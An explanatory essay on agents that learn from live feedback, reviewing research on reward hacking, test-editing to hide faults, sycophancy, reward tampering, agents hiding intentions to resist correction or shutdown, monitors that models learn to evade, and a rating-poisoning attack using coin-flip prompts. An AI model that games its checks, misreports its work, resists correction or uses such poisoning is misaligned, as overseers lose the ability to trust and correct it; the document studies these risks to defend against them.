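A company could distil every session instead of only those with a thumbs-up. That would remove the pressure to please users, but the agent would learn to repeat its bad work as well as its good work. Choosing sessions by closed tickets or sales would bring back the weaknesses of those signals, and letting the agent choose would mean it was grading itself again. Some versions of the method also use outside feedback in the calculation itself, such as a grader's result or a hint taken from a user's correction.

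### Practising in a world the agent wrote

Patel's more speculative proposal, which he calls dreaming, is for the agent to build simulations of its workplace and practise in them. He models this on EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. He says it would probably beat a human beginner after two hours with an unfamiliar game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Such practice could help an agent learn far more from a few days on the job.

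Atari games, however, supply a score that the program playing them didn't invent. An agent that builds its own simulated shop to practice in also has to write the rule for what counts as a good refund. If it wrongly treats store credit as acceptable, its simulated customers will accept store credit, and more practice will make the agent offer it faster and more confidently.

Some systems already have models write their own practice questions. In R-Zero, described by He et al., one model sets problems and another solves them. The problem-setter gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems challenging. But the solver learns by majority vote, and according to *RESTRAIN*, the vote is least reliable when agreement is weak. Absolute Zero, which also sets its own problems, avoids this by using programming tasks and running the code to see what it does.

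*Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) describes a more grounded approach at Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for training models. The company builds simulators from records of deployed agents and keeps correcting the simulators against the real applications. Because the builders control the simulated database, they can start with a known solution, hide it and ask the agent to find it. The simulated task then has a definite answer, even where the real task had none. Brown would still leave the most important decisions, about what counts as good or bad, to a human expert.

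### Where checking is easier than doing

Self-grading works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination may take many tries, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. The model proposed solutions, judged in a separate prompt whether each was correct, and trained on its own judgments.

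Two Qwen3 base models learned much more this way than from a confidence reward. At around 200 updates, the model began to exploit its own checker and the verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. A small instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version of that model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, so a model may be an unreliable checker even when the check is easy.

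Some office work is easier to check than to do. An agent looking for a flight that costs under $300 and lands before noon can check a ticket's price and arrival time far more easily than it can search every route. Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit has no comparable check.

The copy of the agent that approved the refund for the broken kettle had read only the chat. If it had also read the shop's policy and the payment record, it would only have needed to notice that "card" appears in one and "store credit" in the other. The shop would have to supply both documents and prevent the agent being graded from editing them.

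## What is lost when nobody reviews the environment before the agent learns from it?

If the builder of a training environment notices that an agent can edit the records its grader reads, they can fix the flaw before any model trains there. Reviewers look for such flaws systematically, but most of their methods depend on conditions that don't exist in real work.

### How reviewers check a built environment

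Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. The Chinese electronics company trained its MiMo-V2.6 models on coding, office, design and security tasks, and reviewed its coding tasks in several ways:

1. **Are the results stable?** The tests for a requested change must fail before the known solution goes in and pass afterwards. Xiaomi repeats this check eight times.
2. **Do the tests measure the right thing?** A coding agent attempts the task four times, and an auditing agent judges each attempt for itself. If a bad solution passed or a good one failed, the task needs another look.
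3. **Has the solution leaked?** Xiaomi deletes build logs, leftover patches and later entries in the project's history, and restricts network access.
4. **Can an agent cheat?** A "hack agent" tries known tricks and searches for new ones. Xiaomi fixes what it finds and runs it again.
5. **Does the model cheat during training?** Xiaomi audits attempts throughout, and a grader sets the reward to zero when it confirms a cheat.

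Leaked solutions are easy to overlook. In one case, a model had to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing software. It installed a newer version of pytest and looked there for the fix, which can pass every test if copied.

The hack agent found many tricks that Xiaomi had not seen in earlier training, and further rounds exposed more. Xiaomi continued until the hack agent could no longer cheat in any environment. The models still cheated in the final training run, although confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a 1% rate would mean 250 confirmed cheats per step, plus any the grader missed.

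### What live work takes away

| In a built environment | On the job |
|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from the same saved state | A payment or an email can't be unsent |
| The model attempts each task many times | The agent usually gets one attempt |
| The builder often has a correct solution | The company has only the signals that the work leaves behind |
| Conditions change only when the builder changes them | Prices, policies and customers change at any time |
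| Any user is simulated | Real people adjust to the agent |

If the environment can't be reset, a company that fixes a weakness can't rerun the same task to see whether the fix worked. It also can't send a hack agent to look for undeserved refunds, because every refund the agent got would cost real money. It could build a copy of the refund system, but the copy would contain only the weaknesses that somebody had reproduced.

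Comparing several attempts at the same task helps expose bad work that passes the tests, but a live agent makes only one attempt, so there is nothing to compare it with. Xiaomi's grader compares 16 attempts at a task and gives more credit to the better solutions among those that pass. When Xiaomi trained a model on test results without this grader, the model increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to improve its chances of passing. With the grader, it tended to write smaller, more precise changes.

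A reward that was accurate when given can become misleading when conditions change. If a shop stops giving cash refunds in March, an agent that learns from the praise it received for them in February will learn the wrong policy. The agent's own actions also change those conditions, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this feedback loop makes the agent's development more complex.

The environment an agent learns from can include a human supervisor, who, unlike a software test, may check less thoroughly over time. Suppose 20% of an agent's reports contain errors, and the supervisor checks half of all reports and rejects every faulty one found. The supervisor then rejects 10% of all reports. After a few months, the supervisor trusts the agent more and checks only one report in ten, so rejections fall to 2%. The approval rate has risen from 90% to 98%, but the reports are no better. An agent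 that trains on approval will learn whatever makes the supervisor check less, such as writing confident summaries.

### Users who give false verdicts on purpose

Some users will deliberately give a learning system false verdicts, as email providers have seen for years. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to mislead its filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

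*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows a simple way for users to poison a language model through ratings, even though they can't write the answers they rate. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say that a "wag" is an African animal if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up to the false answer and a thumbs-down to the true one. The coin matters because the model must give the false answer often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not so often that training can't make it more common.

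Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. In the more effective version, the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?". The trained model chose the false answer in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. Its general knowledge score hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

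Adding ordinary ratings didn't weaken the attack much. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings push it in many unrelated ones. That would fit Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors in a reward cancel out only when they are unrelated.

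The attack was less successful when the model answered in its own words. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were poisoned. But when 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, 60% of its coding solutions skipped a standard security check. An attacker may therefore find it easier to strengthen a bad habit the model already has than to teach it a new falsehood. These were small models, and commercial developers may filter their ratings in ways the experiment didn't test.

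Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to training. If a company accepts at most five ratings per user, an attacker who needs 100 must control 20 accounts, which is inconvenient but unlikely to stop organised spammers. He also recommends comparing each new model with the old one and testing it on a fixed set of examples. These checks can detect an attack if they happen to cover what the attacker changed.

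Removing the rating buttons would not solve the problem. OpenClaw-RL, for example, counts a thank-you as a reward, so an attacker could poison the agent's training by thanking it whenever it does what the attacker wants.

### Safety training no longer comes last

Developers normally train a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests before they release it. This training is the last to change the model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that learning on the job would remove it.

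Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks, and can drop one that rewards misconduct and add examples of good behaviour to balance the rest. An agent that learns a lot from its work after release could get most of its training from tasks that nobody selected with safety in mind.

Even developers who choose the tasks can't fully predict what a model will learn from them. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. In an agent that learns on the job, such a change would happen after the release tests.

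Some evidence suggests that further training can weaken earlier safety training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and all of them became less safe. One agent that operated a computer had originally refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but it lost both habits after training on its own failures. In some cases safety declined even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. But the tests used older open models and artificial tasks, so the results don't show how fast safety would decline in a real job.

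The LessWrong post's discussion also raises the possibility that an agent will take control of its own reward. Xiaomi could inspect its graders before training, but an agent learning on the job may have access to the software that records its success, perhaps without anyone having checked what it can change there.

### When a safety test goes out of date

If a model's weights and memory stay fixed, users get the same model that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that this stops being true when the model learns from its users.

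One of its examples is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing. After release, some users object to its refusals and say they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth and are pleased when the assistant gives in, so an assistant rewarded for satisfying users gradually refuses less. Attackers who tell the same story are also pleased, and their approval has the same effect. After six months, the original test report no longer describes the assistant accurately.

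Thorough retesting is too slow to keep up with an agent that updates this often. At Composer's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a two-week safety evaluation would be 67 checkpoints out of date when it finished. Cursor's quicker tests catch only the problems they cover. If the agent also learns from the tests, it may learn to recognise them and behave better only during them.

An agent's memory also makes it harder to test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that testers can't easily invent realistic notes for an agent that has worked somewhere for months, because they could produce as much text but not the same long chain of actions and consequences.

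AI companies' risk reports have mostly ignored how models can change after release. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examined reports from five companies. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed how bad motives could spread between copies of a model after release. Anthropic's main reassurance was that the model wasn't good enough at secret, long-term planning. Redwood largely agreed but expected this reassurance to fail soon as models improve.

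### Would limited, readable updates solve the problem?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers these risks much less serious when updates are bounded and legible. Bounded updates keep the agent close to the version that passed the tests. Legible updates are ones people can read, such as written notes. If an agent writes "give angry customers a refund", a manager can find and delete the note, but nobody can reliably remove a single lesson from a model's weights.

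A bound needs a good measure of distance, though. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes retesting a model automatically when it has changed by more than a set amount, but says nobody has fully developed such a method.

Another response is to repeat the safety training, perhaps every day before the updated agent returns to work. That would restore some of the last-mover advantage. Shao and colleagues tried a light version on one small model after it trained itself. Its safety score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. A developer with better data and more computing power could probably raise the score further.

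Learning on the job could also make safety problems easier to fix. When an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, the developer can promptly retrain it on that situation, as Cursor did when Composer started dodging difficult edits. But this depends on someone noticing the problem, and users often miss faults that look like success.

According to the LessWrong post, AI companies will probably be reluctant to publicly release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates, but they might do so anyway if such agents were much more capable and competitors already offered them.

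### Repeating whatever was praised before

Agents that learn through written notes avoid some of the risks of training a model's weights, but they can still learn to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues built 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw a record of earlier actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. The researchers checked whether the agent would repeat an action that had done well before but was wrong now.

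In one case, a patient had been shot, and a medical agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favored what had succeeded before over the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. None of them did so without the memories.

Shao and colleagues also followed a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was steady until round 60, when it fell sharply. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues also describe a service agent that offers refunds nobody has asked for.

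A single memory can therefore change an agent's behaviour abruptly, whereas weight training in their experiments caused a gradual decline. However, the 40 cases were designed to tempt the agent, and the refund result comes from only ten test requests at each point, so neither shows how often real agents would go wrong.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of biased praise separately. The agents started with memories that mixed good and misleading advice. Over three rounds, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. On the question-answering tasks, this raised the share of unsafe answers in the last round by 2 to 9 percentage points for six models. The share was already between 77% and 92% without the praise, so the misleading memories probably caused most of the harm.

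*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested whether agents that remember a successful cheat will use it again. Five models played the word game Wordle ten times in a row. Their memory carried over between games, and there was a hidden way to get the solution. Two models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to find the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

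### Good instructions, remembered too broadly

An agent's memory can also cause harm even when nobody has rewarded bad behaviour. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, let them write their own notes, and then tested them on different tasks where those notes should not have applied.

| Reason for the notes | Later mistake | Model | Without notes | With notes |
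|---|---|---|---|---|
| User didn't want to confirm small clean-ups | Took a high-stakes action without checking | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| User wanted kindness after a painful event | Preferred the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| User had been harmed by uncritical feedback | Found flaws in sound arguments | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Agent had correctly updated old software tests | Cheated on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
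| Agent had correctly updated old software tests | Cheated on impossible coding tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

In the software experiment, the agents first worked on programs that were correct but had out-of-date tests. They often wrote in their notes that they should update the test when it disagreed with the program. Later, they worked on a program that wrongly gave unknown users administrator rights, with a test that caught the fault. Agents with notes changed the test to hide the fault in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of 15 runs without notes.

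Fable 5's result on the impossible coding tasks suggests that a strong model can recognise when a remembered rule doesn't apply. But when its notes showed that users had asked for stricter feedback, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

Liang and colleagues rated 599 notes about skipping confirmation and found that 93% went further than the user's instruction. But how far a note went didn't reliably predict how often the agent would act unsafely. Someone reading the notes might see that they were too broad without knowing which ones were dangerous, which weakens the case for relying on readable memory.

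Keeping the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note helped, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of task. The transcript contained the limits of the user's request, but the agents still applied the request too widely.

Simple warnings have a limited effect too. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Xie and colleagues gave agents safety instructions and a tool for correcting memories. For one model, Qwen3-235B, this reduced the rate of unsafe answers after biased praise from 83% to 27% on questions, but only from 90% to 82% on tasks that involved using software.

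### Who is responsible for what the agent learns?

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives an example of how responsibility can become unclear. A developer trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent uses the product. Over time, the model learns from that use to discriminate illegally, although nobody intended it.

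The insurance agent caused the change by using the model, but probably can't inspect or test it. The developer understands the model best, but no longer controls everything it learns. The software company knows the industry and its rules, and it chose to sell a product that learns. The law has no settled way to divide liability among them.

Responsibility for what an agent learns should depend partly on who controls the reward and the updates. Cursor chooses Composer's reward and approves every checkpoint, so it would be hard to blame an individual programmer for what Composer learns. If a shop rewards its own copy of an agent for closed tickets, much more of the responsibility plausibly belongs to the shop, especially if the agent's developer never saw that reward.

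Current rules mostly treat a model as a finished product. Parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of what they can do. Wilf-Townsend points out that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities while in use. Rules that focus on a developer's practices may also miss changes that happen later, while customers are using the model.

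The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model has learned and replacing one-time approval with continuous certification. Logs would help show whether a harmful habit came from the developer's training or from later use. But continuously monitoring individual copies would create privacy problems, as Wilf-Townsend warns, because a record of what an agent learned at work includes information about the people it worked with.

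## Can users correct the reward while the agent learns from it?

Nobody can find every flaw in a workplace before an agent starts learning there, but users could correct the agent's reward as flaws appear. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) sketches a way to do this. David Silver worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped pioneer reinforcement learning.

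### A reward built from measurements

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that are better than the expert realises. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measurements of the world such as heart rate, exam results, profit or carbon dioxide levels. People's opinions can also be grounded if they concern consequences, as when someone rates a cake after eating it rather than after only reading the recipe.

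No single measurement suits every user, so Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and combine several. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might calculate a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to increase that reward. A second, higher level of training adjusts the network, and therefore the reward, to increase the user's satisfaction.

Suppose a fitness coach's reward gives a weight of 0.5 each to a steps score and a sleep score, both out of 100. The coach recommends long daily walks, which raise the steps score from 60 to 90 and leave sleep at 60, so the reward rises from 60 to 75. But the user complains that their knees hurt. The upper level cuts the weight on steps to 0.2, keeps the weight on sleep at 0.5 and gives a weight of 0.3 to the user's reported comfort, which the walks have lowered from 80 to 30.

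- Without the walks, the new reward is 0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66.
- With the walks, it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 57.

The walks now lower the reward, so the coach learns to recommend fewer of them.

Silver and Sutton argue that people could often correct a bad reward this way, by trial and error, before it did serious damage. They compare this to how people change the goals they set each other when they see someone gaming those goals, and they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They report no experiment with the scheme. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

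The proposal improves on a thumbs-up button because users give feedback on results they have experienced. But the upper level still learns from approval, so it can correct only what users notice. Users will easily notice sore knees, but they may not find out for twenty years that their pension was badly invested.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The argument concerns future agents that are much better at planning than today's, and it has five steps:

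1. An agent pursues the reward as programmed, which may differ from what the programmer meant. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can raise it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.
2. Adding human feedback to the reward doesn't solve this, because something has to measure the feedback too. An agent rewarded for signs of happiness gains by forcing people to show them, or by changing the people.
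3. Choosing among bad rewards doesn't produce a good one. Byrnes imagines an upper level that sets the weights on 100 measurements, and calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit".
4. Developers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. A good enough planner will foresee this and work around it, for example by hiding its intentions.
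5. Nothing else would make such an agent care about people. Most humans have social instincts, and language models pick up much of their behaviour from human writing, but an agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning has neither.

Byrnes concludes that the agent would cooperate with people only for as long as cooperation paid.

The third step is the weakest. Byrnes supports it with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down, which is a fair challenge but doesn't prove that every combination fails. Measurements can also check one another, since a paint shaker raises the step count but doesn't improve the user's resting heart rate. Byrnes replies that each such patch only moves the agent on to the next loophole. That is plausible for an agent with almost unlimited options, but less plausible for one that can only suggest walks.

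The fifth step limits the argument's scope. Byrnes accepts that when a current language model seems kind, this is some evidence that it really is, because its habits come mostly from human text. The argument therefore applies only partly to a support agent built on such a model, though it would apply more strongly if reinforcement learning came to shape most of the agent's behaviour. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

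### Would ordinary debugging be enough?

One commenter on Byrnes's post hoped that the problem would limit itself. An agent isn't very useful if it writes convincing papers with false results, or code that passes its checks but doesn't work. Companies might therefore have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable agents, and the same tools would help make those agents safe.

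Byrnes agreed that ordinary debugging would fix obvious dishonesty, and expected companies to do this very soon for the models of the time. If training can teach a model to get the right answer in mathematics, it can teach the model not to lie flagrantly, because people can detect both correct answers and flagrant lies. But Byrnes didn't think this would make a powerful agent safe, since a company can get useful work from an agent that doesn't care about people at all.

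In Byrnes's example, a person asks the agent to earn $1 billion, checks that the money is really in the bank, and only then presses a reward button. The commenter objected that keeping people as graders would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that the person needs to judge only the result, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes compared the arrangement, which works until the agent can seize the button, to controlling someone's supply of an addictive drug.

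They also disagreed about whether an agent rewarded by the button could produce good research on AI safety. Byrnes thought it couldn't, because the agent would learn to convince the person pressing the button, and experts in that field have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding it.

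Gray Swan's tests partly support Byrnes's prediction about debugging, since some models now rarely cheat, though others often do. The tests don't settle what would happen with an agent that could plan around its developers' corrections.

### An agent that chooses how it will be judged

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mathematically studies a narrower problem, in which an agent is unsure which reward function is right and has to find out while already trying to score well.

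They call everything the agent does and observes its history. A learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability, depending on the history. The agent picks the plan with the highest value:

value of a plan = Σ P(history, given the plan) × Σ P(reward function, given the history) × (that function's score for the history)

The first sum is over all possible histories, and the second is over all candidate reward functions. The agent's actions help determine the history, so they affect both how well the agent does and which reward function will be used to score it.

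In the paper's example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask first. Banking is the easier goal, and a child who should be a banker gets 10 points for becoming one, while a child who should be a doctor gets 1 point for becoming one. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child loses 1 point for asking the mother.

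| Whom the child asks | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal | Goal the child ends up with | Score the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point whichever goal is right. The child still asks the mother, because her answer gives it the easier goal. It loses a point and learns nothing from her.

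Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is riggable if the agent's plan affects the average of the candidate reward functions, with each weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with it. Here, one plan is certain to lead to banking and the other to medicine, so the average depends on the plan.

In an uninfluenceable process, facts that the agent can't change determine the right reward function, and the agent's observations are only evidence about those facts. The child's question would work this way if the parents always agreed, because asking either of them would reveal the answer without affecting it.

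Some processes pass the test for rigging but still let the agent influence its reward. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns a point when the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the reward rule, averaged over the toss, doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

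### What the theorems require

Armstrong and colleagues prove that nobody can rig an uninfluenceable process. A process that the agent can't rig may still be influenceable, but it has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards, and therefore the same best plans, as long as the theory allows a large enough set of possible worlds.

They also prove that if the agent can't rig the process, its best plan is never certain to score worse than some other plan on every candidate reward function. If the agent can rig the process, at least one relabelling of the reward functions would lead it to choose such a plan, as the child does. So rigging won't always cause this harm, but the structure of the process doesn't rule it out.

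These results assume an agent that has an accurate model of how its actions affect the answers it will get, has a fixed number of steps, and picks the plan that maximizes its final score. A language model trained on live feedback instead becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, without calculating which plan is best. It would learn rigging only if it happened to steer a user towards an easier reward and training then credited that steering for the higher scores that followed. Training that scores each reply separately, using the reward function in force at the time, doesn't give the steering credit for later scores. A company might accidentally provide that credit by keeping whichever checkpoint has the best scores over several months, much as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of recommenders.

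The effect appeared in very simple learning agents on a 12-square grid, with money for a banker on one side and a stethoscope for a doctor on the other. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent that hadn't asked could go on treating the two goals as equally likely, so it valued the money at 5 points, half of the 10 it would be worth if the goal were banker. So it never asked and went straight for the money. By its own estimate it earned 4.9 points after the penalty for moving, but by the correct reward it earned −0.1. Fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

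Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its task refers instead to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. Agents with this kind of reward behaved well on the grid, but in a real office someone would have to work out what feedback a customer would have given if the agent had never been switched on.

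Making the reward uninfluenceable also conflicts with correcting it on the job. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", and Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on such modification. Designers of an uninfluenceable reward must settle much more in advance, which an agent that learns in an unfamiliar workplace was supposed to make unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process can be almost impossible to rig and still easy to change.

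### Pleasing the user, choosing whom to ask, and changing the record

An agent can get better feedback in three ways without doing better work. Suppose the fitness coach's user would honestly rate this week 6 out of 10.

The coach might please the user by praising a lazy week so warmly that the user gives it a 9. Language models have already learned to please users, both in OpenAI's GPT-4o update and in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

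The coach might also ask for the rating on Sunday after a long sleep instead of on Friday after a hard run, or ask the user's easygoing partner. Every answer would be sincere, but the coach would have chosen which one counted. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example does the same thing, though their evidence comes only from the simple agents on the grid. Cursor's Composer is a different case, because it learned to ask needless questions to avoid a bad score under a reward that stayed the same. For language models, choosing when or whom to ask to get an easier reward remains a theoretical risk. It would be hard to spot, because no single request for feedback would look wrong.

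Finally, the coach might open the database and change the 6 to a 9, which researchers call reward tampering. Language models have done something close to this in tests. For example, Golechha and colleagues' coding models learned to interfere with the software that checked their work. A deployed agent that rewrites its users' verdicts and then trains on the result is still hypothetical.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on small grid puzzles, including one with a related way to game the reward. The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one square on the grid makes them all look watered. GPT-5-mini's reward averaged 13.3, but its hidden score, which counted only real watering, was 3.4. The gap is consistent with the model exploiting that square, but the prompt never explained the goal, and the reward was far below the maximum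 of about 55. Good scores on such puzzles can also mislead. One model did very well on a test of whether agents resist being switched off, because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. But the four puzzles they used for training didn't include the tomato puzzle, so the result is more about ordinary gaming than tampering.

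In theory, whether an agent gains by tampering depends on how it evaluates its plans. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Everitt, Hutter and others on designs that remove the incentive to tamper. For example, changing the 6 to a 9 gains the coach three points if it judges the plan by the number it expects to find in the database. The coach gains nothing if it applies its current reward function to the user's steps and sleep, because the edit doesn't change either.

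Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the second kind of evaluation, because it strengthens whatever behavior came before a high reward, including an accidental edit. Byrnes compares this to addiction: someone who fully understands a drug may not want to take it, but trying it once can change what they want.

An agent that judges every plan by its current reward may also have a reason to resist corrections to that reward. Before the user complained about sore knees, the coach's reward weighted steps and sleep equally, and the walks had raised the score to 75. If the user's correction ends the walks, the score under that original reward falls back to 60. A coach that could foresee this would have a reason to talk the user out of complaining, unless its designers had also prevented it from taking future corrections into account.

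## Which safeguards reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Agents learn to game a reward when gaming earns more than honest work. The most direct safeguard is to inspect some of the work and deduct reward for any cheating found.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose gaming raises the reward by 0.3 per task. Experts audit a random 5% of tasks, and when they audit a gamed task they catch the cheating 80% of the time. They therefore catch 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of gamed tasks, and gaming changes the average reward by:

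0.3 − 0.04 × penalty

The penalty has to exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.04 = 7.5 to make gaming unprofitable, which is 25 times what the agent gains by it. More auditing brings the figure down:

| Share of tasks audited | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 3.75 |
| 25% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.375 |

Agents learn poorly from a penalty that is heavy but rare. If an agent updates after every 16 tasks and games all of them, there is a 52% chance (0.96¹⁶) that the auditors catch none, and that update then treats gaming as a success. A heavy penalty also makes auditors' mistakes more harmful. If they wrongly accuse 5% of the honest work they check, the penalty has to rise to 8, and an agent will sometimes lose 8 points for making a good refund.

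A company could avoid this by training only on audited tasks. The last row of the table then applies, and a penalty of 0.4 is enough, but the agent learns from only 5% of its work. The audits also take experts' time. At 1,000 tasks a day and 15 minutes per audit, checking 5% takes 12.5 hours a day.

### When the auditor is a model

A model can cheaply monitor every task for gaming. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how well such monitors work during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times.

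Some of their monitors were artificial: each took the true labels for whether attempts were cheating and flipped some at random. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though only about 35% of honest attempts solved the problem. The results broadly followed this arithmetic, and there was less hacking with more accurate monitors.

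Realistic monitors did much worse, and most runs with them still ended in hacking. One was a larger language model acting as judge, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. An artificial monitor with only 70% accuracy did as well or better, although the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training began. The artificial monitor's errors had no pattern, but the realistic monitors repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake, and training favoured the hacks they missed.

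This undermines the audit calculation, which assumes that auditors keep catching 80% of cheating. If their misses follow a pattern, that rate will fall as the agent learns. Heavier penalties may not compensate, because Wong and colleagues found that stronger or more frequent intervention suppressed hacking more but was also more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor.

Adding easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor, presumably because honest work then earned reward more often. In two other settings, some better-designed interventions brought hacking back to its level before training. One setting was a medical chat in which the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.

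### Testing each checkpoint

Audits find cheating after a customer has received the work. Testing each checkpoint can stop a worse model from reaching customers, and Cursor already does this with Composer.

Tests of the original model can't replace these. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) deliberately prepared models that looked safe but became much less safe after a single update on harmless data. One small Llama model stayed much less safe through hundreds of further updates. Ordinary models are unlikely to be this fragile, but tests before the update can't rule that out.

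Testing each checkpoint takes computing power and time, and quick tests can miss slow changes. Suppose an agent's cheating rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each checkpoint. A test of a few hundred tasks won't detect that change from one checkpoint to the next, but with a checkpoint every five hours, the rate rises by about 14 points in a month. The company should therefore compare each checkpoint with both the previous one and the last version that passed a full evaluation.

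### Keeping one measure out of training

A test is more informative if the agent was never trained to score well on it. A shop could reward its agent for closing tickets and use a monthly customer survey only as a check. Meta did something similar when it used a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a checkpoint of its ad-writing tool.

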